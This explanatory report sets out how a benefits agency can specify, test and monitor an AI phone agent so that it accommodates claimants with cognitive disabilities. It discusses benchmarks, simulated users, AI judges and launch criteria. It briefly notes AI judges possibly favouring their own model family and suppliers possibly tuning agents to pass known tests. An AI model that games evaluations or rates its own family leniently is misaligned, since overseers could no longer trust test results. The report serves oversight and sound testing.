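| Part | Rule 6: refusing an accommodation |
|---|---|
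| Trigger | The claimant asks for a change that the agent can't make |
| Required | Tell her that a caseworker will decide and by what date. Pass on the request in her own words and pause the reply date |
| Forbidden | Saying no, calling the request impossible, or talking her out of it |
| Limit | The caseworker decides within five working days and may refuse only on grounds that the law allows |
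| Override | A different official, if the claimant appeals |

A sentence like "Most people find the phone easier" breaks rule 6. It refuses nothing, but Denise would drop her request after hearing it.

Nothing in Denise's first renewal call would have triggered any of the six rules. The specification therefore also needs requirements that the agent follows on every call: asking questions that she can't answer with a bare yes, offering to accept payslips, and providing the written list of changes to report. Rule 4 would have helped the following June by keeping her claim open.

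### NDBench and the case for naming behaviours

An agency might find it simpler to tell the model that a claimant has a cognitive disability and let it decide how to accommodate them. Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested something close to this in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*. Their benchmark, NDBench, concerns neurodivergent people, a group that includes autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia. One of its measures is how far a model encourages masking, or hiding neurodivergent traits to seem normal.

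The study tested two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 24 questions. Some questions asked for help with planning or for a technical explanation, and others described distress. The rest invited advice on masking. In one, a user whose boss wants him to "read the room" asks how to force himself to act more normal. The models answered each question with no background, with a profile of the user, and with the profile plus explicit instructions. The four profiles covered ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. Two language models scored each of the 576 answers.

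With the profile alone, answers had about one and a half more headings on average, and words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were less than a quarter as common. With both the profile and the instructions, answers were 22% longer than with no background. The table shows the average masking score, from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more encouragement to mask.

| Model | No background | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
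|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile barely affected the score, while the instructions reduced it by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. One instruction told the models not to advise users to mask or "seem normal". A user with an autism profile but no such instruction would therefore have received a neatly organised answer that was about as likely to tell him to hide his autism as an answer given without the profile.

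These percentages are less certain because Gupta and Buryi report inconsistent figures. Another passage in their paper gives lower masking scores with instructions, 0.29 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-5, which would make both reductions about 48%. Masking fell with instructions under either set of scores. The paper also gives two sets of figures for how well the scoring models agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the text has 0.835 for masking and 0.735 for how well an answer acknowledged the user's experience, but the table has 0.808 and 0.700. All four figures are above the threshold of 0.67 that Gupta and Buryi had set in advance.

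No neurodivergent people rated the answers, so NDBench doesn't show that anyone would prefer the instructed versions. The scoring models also gave conflicting ratings of which answers were infantilising or stereotyped, so the benchmark provides no reliable evidence about either. And the instructions forbade the behaviour that the masking score measured, so an improvement in that score is unsurprising.

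The models didn't infer the safeguard from the profile, but they followed it more often when somebody wrote it down. The agency should likewise expect models to follow "don't fill the field with last year's answer" more often if the specification includes it, and shouldn't expect "this claimant has an intellectual disability" to produce that behaviour. The clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested on posts about suicide worked in much the same way.

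Agencies should also be wary of copying a ready-made prompt for neurodivergent users. The NDBench instructions tell the model to "decide and act" instead of asking clarifying questions when it has enough information to proceed. That may suit someone who wants help tidying a kitchen, but in a renewal it could lead the model to accept Denise's first "yes" about her income. Even with instructions, the masking scores didn't fall to zero, so the agency can't rely on a prompt for anything that must happen every time.

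### Fixed rules and the model's judgment

Each rule involves some decisions that need judgment and some that don't. No list of phrases can cover every way of asking for help, as callers to Social Security found, so the model has to judge whether "I'll only forget this" is a request for help. If it is, ordinary software can reliably pause the reply deadline.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
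| Whether the claimant has asked for a change | The model, which treats doubtful cases as requests |
| How to shorten a question | The model, using wording the agency has tested |
| Counting failures, pausing dates, blocking automatic closure | Ordinary software |
| Making a change on the list | The agent |
| Approving a home visit or another change with a real cost | A caseworker |
| Refusing any change | A caseworker |
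| Stopping, reducing or closing a claim | A caseworker, after the check before a sanction |

Fixed rules can also produce bad results. A claimant who answers "don't know" to two questions because she is looking for her glasses doesn't need a handover, but rule 2 moves her closer to one. The agency can accept that because an unnecessary handover takes only a few minutes. It should be less tolerant of the model's errors in judgment, since nobody may notice them. If the model mistakes Denise's pause for a sign that she has finished, for example, the call will look normal in the log.

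OpenAI discusses this tension in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in situations nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines the person's agency. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. In Denise's case, the agent can mention that chat would give her longer to answer, but it should continue by phone if she prefers.

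### Why the AI never has the last word on a refusal

Rules 1 and 6 let the agent grant an accommodation but not refuse one, mainly because many claimants won't challenge a refusal. If an agency let the agent refuse and offered an appeal, Denise would agree with "I'm afraid we can't do that" too. A right of appeal protects people who object, but the claimants least likely to object include many who need the accommodation most.

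The agent also lacks the facts to refuse lawfully. Before refusing, an agency usually has to weigh cost, resources and whether the change would alter the service itself, and the agent has only a phone call and part of a file. If it wrongly refuses an evening call, Denise could lose her income, whereas wrongly agreeing to one would only slightly inconvenience the agency.

Suppose 10,000 people renew, 4% of them ask for something that isn't on the list, and a caseworker takes 20 minutes to decide each request. That is 400 requests and about 133 hours, or three and a half weeks of one employee's time. Some of these hours may already be in the agency's estimate for handovers. The agency can reduce this time by studying the requests and adding common ones to the list. If 250 of the 400 people want a text message the day before the call, adding that option leaves 150 requests and 50 hours.

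A better objection is that humans may refuse more often, or less fairly, than software would, as the earlier evidence on employers and British benefits staff suggests. This is a good reason to give the agent a long list of changes it can grant without asking anyone, but it doesn't justify letting the agent refuse, because under rule 6 a human can refuse only requests the agent couldn't grant.

The rule can still become a formality. If the agent sends each request with "recommend refusal" attached, a busy caseworker may click to agree. The caseworker should see Denise's own words and no recommendation. The agency should also count refusals by office and type of request, so that a manager can see when one office turns down every home visit. The claimant waits up to five days for an answer, which is tolerable only because rule 6 pauses the reply date.

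### Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025) is probably the most detailed published standard on this subject. It is voluntary. Its definition of disability covers intellectual, cognitive and learning impairments, including those that come and go or aren't evident to others.

The standard goes further than rule 6 on human decisions. An organisation that uses AI to make or assist decisions must let the people affected choose a process without AI, or one in which a human directly oversees and verifies the decision. The alternative must be as complete and timely as the AI process. Denise could therefore ask for a caseworker from the beginning, without failing any questions first. If AI replaces human decision-makers, the organisation must keep enough people with the expertise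 to decide fairly about disabled people. The standard also bars organisations from making AI-assisted decisions about disabled people without their informed consent and understanding. A "yes" from Denise at the start of a call would hardly meet that condition.

These requirements are strict because of a problem the standard calls statistical discrimination. A system learns from what most people do, so it can be wrong about somebody unusual even if its data includes disabled people in the right proportion. More data about people with intellectual disabilities wouldn't necessarily help a claimant who has an intellectual disability, speaks two languages and stutters.

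Several other requirements belong in the agency's specification:

- Organisations refrain from using AI for emotion analysis of disabled people, which supports the ban on scoring voices in rule 5.
- If an AI tool is itself the accommodation, such as automatic captions, the organisation checks with the person whether it works for them.
- Disabled people test the system before launch, for fair pay, and neutral experts check a product before the organisation buys it.
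- People or their representatives can contest decisions, and can do so anonymously.
- The organisation keeps a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers.

The registry could be awkward for a small agency, because a description such as "claimant with Down syndrome, garden centre employee" might identify someone in a small town. The entries would have to leave out a lot of detail.

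The standard contains no rules for most of what happened to Denise. It doesn't cover requests made in ordinary words, repeated misunderstanding, a supporter joining the conversation, missed deadlines or distress during a call. Accessibility Standards Canada chose to set out processes and intended outcomes because disabled people's needs vary and AI keeps changing, and it plans more precise technical guidance. That choice is reasonable for a standard that also covers airports and banks, but an agency could consult disabled people, publish its registry and still have an agent that closes claims on the eleventh day, at least until somebody noticed the outcome.

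Disability:IN's *Disability-Inclusive AI*, a checklist for business leaders, has a similar gap. It recommends avoiding fully automated rejections and asks whether job candidates can opt out of AI screening without penalty. One of its better questions is which assumptions about "normal" behaviour, communication and speed are built into the model. A supplier will answer that question with a description, and the buyer still needs a rule such as the eight-second wait to check it against.

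### What the model developers' documents add

The agency's supplier will probably build its agent on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

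Two of the five values are close to what Denise needs, though none is specific to disability. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A developer could accept both values and still disagree with the agency about how long to wait for an answer.

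The guidance on context is more specific. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, avoid treating a single request as a lasting preference, and ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when a mistake could have serious consequences. In one of the Spec's examples, an automatic bill-paying agent checks with the user before paying if the bank details have changed. This fits the renewal, where the agency already records what Denise asked for but does not record a guess at a diagnosis.

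The Spec's chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gives them, could work against Denise. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. OpenAI wants models to follow this order even when some people would disagree with the result, because otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Preferences that a model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If the agency's prompt tells the model to finish every call within five minutes, and the model infers from Denise's pauses that she needs ten, it has to follow the five-minute limit. The agency therefore has to put her accommodation in its own instructions, where it has the same rank as the time limit, and state which of the two takes priority.

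*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and is the final authority on them within the company. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A model with good character might handle Ruth's call about the poison better than one that follows rules, since nobody would have written a rule for that call. But a tester can't tell from a recording whether an agent was wise, so the agency needs its six rules whichever model it uses. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so a buyer should ask which kind the supplier uses.

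Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the evaluations OpenAI uses to test for this, but they measure compliance with OpenAI's document, not the agency's. The documents also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another revision on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the October one. The specification should name the model version the agency approved and require new tests before the supplier changes it.

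### Protections the agency may not switch off

Constantin reports that most of the rules in OpenAI's Spec are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The agency therefore can't count on the model's developer to protect Denise from the agency's own settings. A manager whose targets depend on call length could cut the wait from eight seconds to one and raise the handover limit from three failures to eight, which would keep every rule in the specification but leave them little help to her.

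The specification should separate the settings that managers may adjust from those that they may not. They can change the agent's voice, its greeting and its calling hours, and they can lengthen the wait but not shorten it below the tested minimum. Five protections stay on:

- A claimant can reach a person by asking in any words.
- Only a person can refuse an accommodation.
- Only a person can stop, reduce or close a claim.
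- The reply date pauses while the claimant waits for the agency.
- The distress rule applies to every call.

The supplier should build these rules into the software, outside the prompt and the manager's control panel. If the phone lines to caseworkers fail, the agent can't transfer anyone, but it can still pause every reply deadline until the lines work again.

Some protections will need changing, perhaps because a test shows that the distress rule alarms people who are only tired. The agency should name one senior official who can approve a change, and require new tests with disabled people first. Accessibility Standards Canada similarly requires a traceable chain of human responsibility. Under its standard, if a system no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, the organisation must stop using it until the problem is fixed. The contract must also include a right to halt or terminate.

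The agency pays the supplier, so it could order the supplier to remove these locks. A contract protects Denise from a hurried manager but not from agency leaders who have decided to save money. Her only protection from them is the law and whoever is willing to enforce it. A written specification would at least help those enforcers by showing that the agency knew what claimants like Denise needed and chose to remove it.

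## Testing whether the system accommodates people

The agency now has rules that a tester can check against a recording. It should test the agent in four stages, starting with the cheapest and safest, to remove the obvious faults before any disabled person encounters them.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-pair cases | Whether a change in wording alone changes the result | Whether claimants talk that way, or what happens in a long call |
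| Simulated users | Faults that appear over many turns | How often people would meet those faults |
| Sessions with disabled people | Where people get stuck, and often why | Rare failures or precise failure rates |
| Live monitoring | What happens to claimants over months | Harm that nobody reports or looks for |

*VIP-Sim* (2025), a paper on a tool that simulates vision impairment for designers, supports this order. It cites the view that people who don't represent the intended users are suitable only for preliminary evaluation. Disabled people should still help from the first stage by suggesting and checking test cases.

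### Matched-pair cases

A matched-pair test keeps the facts of a case the same and changes only how the person communicates them. The tester writes down the facts, such as that a claimant has worked four days a week since Easter, and what the agency should record. One caller gives these facts in plain, ordered sentences. The other gives the same facts after a six-second pause, in a jumbled order, with a self-correction ("six, sixteen"), or in the middle of a complaint about something else. If the agent usually handles the first version correctly but fails on the second, the difference in communication is the likely cause.

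Someone who didn't write the second version should check that its facts match the first, because rewriting can easily alter them, as Priest found with consumer complaints. The tester should play the calls over the real phone line to test the speech recognition and the silence limit as well as the language model. The voices should belong to people who speak that way, recorded with their permission and for pay, because an actor imitating a stroke survivor doesn't show how the agent responds to a real one.

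The agency also has to define success before it sees any results. A renewal call could count as a success if the agent enters the right figures in the right fields, or if it hands the caller to a caseworker when the rules require it. The agency needs to count these handovers separately, because if plain speakers finish in five minutes while everyone who pauses waits for a caseworker, both groups may count as successes even though one gets slower service.

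Language models can also give different results for identical input, so the tester should run some of the plain versions twice and count how often the results differ. If they differ in 8% of cases, a similar rate of difference between plain and atypical wording is little evidence that the wording affected the results.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose the agency runs 400 pairs and gets these invented results:

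| | Atypical wording succeeds | Atypical wording fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording succeeds | 308 | 60 | 368 |
| Plain wording fails | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

Plain wording succeeds in 92% of cases and atypical wording in 81%, a gap of 11 percentage points. Pairs with the same result in both versions don't affect the gap, so the agency can calculate it from the 60 pairs that succeeded only in plain wording and the 16 that succeeded only in atypical wording:

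Gap = (60 − 16) ÷ 400 = 0.11

The standard error estimates how much this gap would vary if the agency repeated the test with other cases of the same kind. For matched pairs it is:

Standard error = √(60 + 16 − (60 − 16)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = √71.16 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.021

95% interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.021 ≈ 0.07 to 0.15

The gap is therefore probably between 7 and 15 points. If wording made no difference, the 60 and the 16 would both be close to 38, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

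The calculation assumes 400 separate cases. If the tester wrote 40 cases and reworded each ten times, one badly written case could count as ten failures, and the interval would be too narrow.

The overall gap can also hide a much larger gap in one kind of call. Suppose 50 of the 400 pairs involved a caller who corrected himself, and these pairs account for 30 of the 60 and 2 of the 16. The gap is then 56 points for self-corrections and under 5 for everything else, so the agency would know to fix how the system handles self-corrections first.

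A small test can easily miss a large gap. For example, a test might use 40 pairs of requests, of which 6 succeed only in plain wording and 2 only in atypical wording. The gap in success rates is then 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24. A supplier could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", although the result is compatible with a gap of more than 20 points.

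### Simulated users and PersonaChatBench

A tester can use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person talking to the system under test. The tester gives it facts about Denise and her habit of saying yes, then runs hundreds of calls overnight. The simulated user can respond to any question, whereas a fixed script stops making sense when the agent asks something unexpected. A fixed script also can't reproduce Denise's main difficulty, because what she agrees to depends on what the agent asks.

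*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the matched-pair idea to whole conversations. It tests 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. Several simulated users bring the same task to the model, each following a card, hidden from the model, that describes how the user behaves and what they want. Except in mathematics tutoring, the conversations about a task also share an opening question and the model's first reply.

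The benchmark scores task success separately from whether the model met the needs that the user expressed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average for task success (80.5 out of 100), and GPT-6 Astra had the highest for needs (91.3). The two scores can differ widely for the same user. In customer service, the simulated customer who doubts his own memory had the highest average of any persona for task success (78.7) and the lowest for needs (37.1). He wanted the agent to check a fact against his record, but the agent often finished the case without checking.

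None of the eight customers or five patients in the benchmark has a cognitive disability. The personas in the other areas vary mainly in knowledge and preferences, such as how much explanation a student or software developer wants. The personas most like a claimant such as Denise are the customer who doubts himself and another who gives up, saying "never mind", as soon as the agent refuses something.

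In 34 of the customer service cases, the agent had to refuse a request, then take a callback number and pass the case to a manager. Deng and colleagues examined these cases for 14 models and found that completion fell from 72% with an ordinary customer to 48% with one who gave up. The models mostly made the right decision but hadn't finished when the customer left. A benefits agency could adapt this persona into a claimant who hangs up halfway through to fetch her sister, and check that the deadline pauses.

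The health results are relevant to people who give short answers. The models played doctors to simulated patients with identical medical histories. When patients knew some medicine and volunteered information, the models covered about 7 points more of the necessary questions and got about 16 points more of the patient's history than when patients were private, hurried and knew little. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 for meeting expressed needs but only 41.0 for covering the questions. It did nearly everything the patients asked but missed much of what they hadn't mentioned. An agent like that would be pleasant to Denise, who asks for nothing, but would renew her claim with the wrong hours because it hadn't asked about them.

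Deng and colleagues' benchmark scores a need only if the user voices it and the model then has a chance to respond. That is a fair way to test models, but an agency that copied it would never score Denise's need for a second way to report her income. The agency should list in advance what the agent has to find out or offer without being asked, and count each omission as a failure.

### Simulating cognitive impairment by steering a model

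Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, tried to simulate cognitive impairment directly, so that clinicians could practise talking to patients who have it. Telling a model to act as a patient with a poor memory gives little control over how severe the problem is. They instead altered the model's internal activity as it wrote:

1. They had a language model write contrasting pairs of instructions and replies, one showing a particular deficit and one showing none.
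2. They ran the pairs through a model and averaged the differences in its internal activity. This average, called a steering vector, represents the direction from healthy speech towards the deficit.
3. As the model wrote each reply, the software added the vector at some words or parts of words and not at others. The severity setting is the probability of adding it each time.

The software changes the model's internal state *h* to *h* + *z* × *v*, where *v* is the steering vector, scaled to a suitable strength, and *z* is 1 with probability *s* and otherwise 0. At *s* = 0.2 the simulated patient slips occasionally, and at *s* = 0.8 the steering affects most of what he says.

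The researchers used this method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to simulate deficits in memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning and social cognition. Human judges read ten-turn conversations and could name up to two deficits in each. They named the intended deficit in 82% to 84% of conversations, compared with 68% to 70% for the best alternative method. In about three out of ten conversations, they named a deficit the researchers hadn't intended. The judges were good at ranking mild, moderate and severe versions of the same patient, scoring 0.92 out of 1.

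An agency could use this method to find the point at which its agent starts to record wrong answers. It could run the same renewal with a simulated claimant whose memory slips a little, then more, then constantly. The agency would need to interpret the results cautiously, because the steering vectors came from examples written by a language model, not from patients' speech. The vectors therefore capture how a language model portrays memory loss. The judges were volunteers from the researchers' group and their colleagues, and they may picture memory loss the same way. The severity setting doesn't correspond to a clinical score. The simulated patients also communicate only in text and have one deficit at a time, whereas many claimants have several.

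One check on the social cognition vector shows how a stereotype could enter the test. When Zhang and colleagues applied the vector and asked the model what a symbol represented, the model swore and refused to answer. An agency that tested its agent on a simulated caller like this would learn how the agent handles abuse but very little about how it treats autistic claimants. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) likewise warns that an AI agent for dementia care may perform well with unrealistic simulated patients and fail with real ones.

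### Why a pass with simulated users is weak evidence

Simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, even when no disability is being simulated. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with real users on the tasks from about 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that relied on prompts averaged between 309 and 2,102, disclosed more about themselves and gave much more praise. The seventh, which Microsoft had trained on real users' messages, was closer to real behaviour in most respects.

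Testing with simulated users can make an agent appear to work better than it does with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also held back details at first and complained more. Short, incomplete answers are common among people with cognitive disabilities, so the simulators leave out much of what the agency most needs to test.

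The agency can't correct for this by subtracting 14 points from every score, because simulators err in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people in four countries 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Switching simulators changed the agent's overall score by up to 9 points.

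Simulators also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some people than for others. Among Americans, the average error was about 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues didn't test people with cognitive disabilities, whose speech may be even less familiar to a language model.

Writing a more detailed persona doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote one based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviour became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of AI stand-ins for people in design research, found that personas changed the stand-ins' behaviour only superficially. Deng and colleagues report that in the health conversations in PersonaChatBench, an AI auditor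 found visible evidence of the assigned traits 81% of the time for the most forthcoming patient but only 18% of the time for the most guarded one.

A failure with a simulated user is still useful because the agency can search the recording for the fault, though sometimes the fault will be in the simulator. A pass shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool that simulates how neurodivergent people might use an interface, has a similarly limited purpose. Its designers use the simulation to examine their own assumptions, not to speak for neurodivergent people or replace them in research.

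### Sessions with disabled people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The benefits agency has to include claimants with intellectual disability, autism, dementia, brain injury and psychosis, whom advocacy groups can help find. Some claimants should come with the supporter who normally helps them, and others alone.

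Perhaps 24 people would be enough for a first round. If a fault affects one caller in ten, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 24 will meet it. Among five people with dementia, the chance is only 41%, so the sessions could easily miss a fault that affects only them. The sessions also can't establish a failure rate. If 3 of the 24 end up with the wrong income on file, the true rate could be anything from about 3% to 32%.

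Role-play, the usual method, works poorly here because participants would have to remember an invented person's job and hours while following the call, and a failure could come from the acting. Participants could instead visit the test centre on several days over a fortnight, and the agent could then ask which days they came. These questions resemble those about Denise's shifts, and the testers know the right answers.

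The testers should compare what the agent recorded with those answers, then ask each participant what they have to do next. They should not rely on "Was that all right for you?", because people who say yes to the agent will say yes to the tester too. Asking a participant to choose between two versions of a question, played in random order, gives better information. If a participant got stuck, the tester can play back that part of the call and ask what they thought the agent meant.

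The agency should pay participants what it pays other outside testers, because they are giving it expert advice. They should receive the full amount even if they leave after five minutes, since otherwise they may carry on in distress for the money. The agency should also pay travel costs and pay supporters separately. Before the test, it has to check whether the payment would reduce anyone's benefits and explain the answer in writing.

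Many people who take part in the tests depend on the agency for their income and may think that doing badly will count against them. An independent organisation should therefore run the sessions, and staff who decide claims should never learn who took part. The test calls should use a copy of the system that can't affect a real claim. To check consent, the organiser asks "What can you do if you want to stop?" and waits for the participant to answer in their own words. A card marked "Stop" on the table helps people who find it hard to interrupt.

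Nobody should ask a participant who has been suicidal to act out a crisis so that the agency can test its distress rule. Trained staff can make the test calls from scripts, and people who have been through a crisis can comment on the recordings if they want to.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the agency has now run 300 trials of the whole process, including what caseworkers do with the agent's records, and nobody has wrongly lost a claim. The true rate of wrongful closures could still be close to 1%. If it were exactly 1%, each trial would have a 99% chance of ending without one, and the chance of 300 such trials in a row would be:

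0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the system wrongly ended benefits in 1% of cases, an agency would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore only just rule out a rate of 1%. For any number of trials without a failure, the highest rate the agency can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With 100,000 claimants, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 people wrongly losing their benefit. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the agency would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to callers like the ones it tested.

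Some protections can be checked without sampling. Ordinary software enforces the rule that the agent can't close a claim, so engineers can inspect the code and try every route around it. The agency can reserve its trials for the parts that depend on a model's judgment, such as recognising "I'll only forget this" as a request for help.

### When an AI judge is too unreliable

People can't listen to thousands of test calls, so the agency will want a language model to score them. The agency should first use ordinary software for the checks it can handle, such as whether the agent waited eight seconds or paused the deadline. The agency may need a model to score whether the agent recognised a request.

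*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to assess how chatbots affect people's wellbeing across 48,540 conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That may be good enough for a rough comparison of models, but not for finding rare failures. If such a judge scored 1,000 calls, 10 of them failures, and had the same error rate on good and bad calls, it would catch about 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly flag about 165 good calls.

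Errors like these also distort the matched-pair result. A judge that is wrong in one case out of six, whatever the wording, shrinks an 11-point gap to about 7 points:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × error rate) = 11 × (1 − 2 × 0.167) ≈ 7.3

If the judge makes more mistakes with atypical wording than with plain wording, those mistakes can also make a gap appear where none exists or hide a real one.

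AI judges can also be lenient or biased. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated a customer service agent as far more human-like than did the people who had dealt with it, though it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task. In PersonaChatBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna simulated most of the users and did most of the judging. The six OpenAI models took the top six places for meeting users' needs in finance, and Deng and colleagues couldn't rule out that the judge favoured models from its own family. The agency should choose an agent and a judge from different developers.

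Before relying on a judge, the agency should have two people independently score 200 calls, half in plain wording and half in atypical wording, without seeing the judge's scores. It should not use the judge for a measure if any of these is true:

- The judge's error rate is as large as the difference the agency wants to detect.
- The judge makes clearly more errors on atypical wording.
- The two people often disagree with each other, which means that nobody has defined the measure well enough to automate it.

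Some measures will fail this check however good the judge is. Ratings from NDBench's scoring models agreed well on masking but conflicted on what was infantilising. The people who would receive the reply should decide what is infantilising. People, rather than models, should also decide whether a claimant understood a rule and whether somebody in danger got help.

A simple pass-or-fail check isn't always safer than the judge. The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used passes a conversation if the final database entry exactly matches the expected one. People judged that 71% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agency that uses a check like this should have someone listen to a sample of both the passes and the failures.

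### How an average hides harm

Once the agent is calling real claimants, the agency will probably watch the overall closure rate, which can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 100,000 people are up for renewal and 5% of them lose their claims, the same share as last year. The manager would see nothing unusual, even if 2,000 of those people have difficulties that the agent handles badly and 20% of that group lose their claims.

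| | Claimants | Closures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 4,600 | 4.7% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

Members of the affected group are more than four times as likely as everyone else to lose a claim. If the rates were equal, about 94 of them would lose their claims instead of 400, but the overall rate would fall only from 5% to 4.7%. A late holiday or a postal strike could cause a change that small. The average can also improve while the group fares badly, just as Social Security's average speed of answer could fall while callers waited an hour for a callback.

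### Monitoring without forced disclosure

Many claimants won't disclose a disability, so the agency should start by sorting calls by what happened in them. It can compare rates of claim closure and payment error for calls in which two attempts at a question got no usable answer, a supporter joined, the claimant hung up early, or a callback never connected. If people who hung up early lose their claims three times as often as others, the agency has found a problem without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

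A small team outside the claims department can keep these records out of claimants' profiles by linking each call to its outcome through a random code and deleting the code once the outcome is known. The team publishes totals and combines groups so small that their members could be identified.

This method would miss Denise, whose calls go smoothly. To catch errors like hers, a caseworker should take a random sample of smooth calls every month, perhaps 200, and compare the recorded answers with payslips or wage records. The agency should then correct any mistakes the caseworker finds.

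A voluntary survey that claims staff never see can add information about disability. Even a low response rate can be enough with this many claimants. If one in ten of the 2,000 affected claimants responds, a 20% closure rate would mean about 40 closures among those 200 people, compared with about 9 at the general rate. This assumes that people who respond fare about as well as those who don't. They may fare better, because someone who has lost a claim and can't cope with letters is unlikely to fill in a survey.

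Advocates often notice a fault before it shows up in the statistics. The agency should give them a named contact, log each report and listen to the calls involved within a few days. Three similar stories from different towns are reason enough to check for a wider problem. The agency should also phone a random sample of people whose claims have closed and ask what happened, because people who gave up won't appear in any measure of completed calls.

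### Results that should stop a launch

The agency should write down what would stop the launch before testing begins, because once a launch date is public it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. These limits are starting points:

| Result | Why it stops the launch |
|---|---|
| The agent closes a claim or refuses an accommodation by itself, even once | The software should make this impossible |
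| The agent ends a call with someone who may be in danger, even once | The harm could be irreversible |
| The upper end of the matched-pair interval is above 3 points overall, or above 10 for any one pattern | The agency can't rule out a serious disadvantage |
| Plain or atypical wording succeeds less often than it does with the agency's caseworkers | Equal treatment is no comfort if the agent fails everybody |
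| A participant would have lost money, and no later check would have caught the error | Claimants like that person will meet the same fault |

The invented result of 11 points, with an interval of 7 to 15, fails the third test by a wide margin. The test uses the upper end of the interval so that a supplier can't pass by running very few pairs. The 40-pair result wasn't statistically significant, but it also fails because the upper end of its interval is near 24 points.

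Delay can also harm claimants. If they now wait an hour for a hurried caseworker, an imperfect agent might serve most of them better, including many with cognitive disabilities. This supports a limited launch once the agent has met the first, second and last tests, but not giving the agent to all 100,000 claimants, because the people it fails are the least likely to ask for something else. In a limited launch, the agency could offer the agent to volunteers, keep the caseworkers' line open to everyone, and have a caseworker approve each renewal before it takes effect.

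After the supplier fixes the fault, the agency should test again with new cases, since the supplier may have adjusted the agent to suit the old ones. Suppose that, of 400 new pairs, 10 succeed only in the plain wording and 8 succeed only in the atypical wording. The gap is then half a percentage point, with an interval from about −1.6 to 2.6, and the agent passes the overall part of the third test. It should then handle perhaps 1,000 renewals, with a caseworker checking each one, before the agency lets it call anyone else. The same limits apply after the launch, and the agency needs enough caseworkers to take over the calls if it has to switch the agent off.
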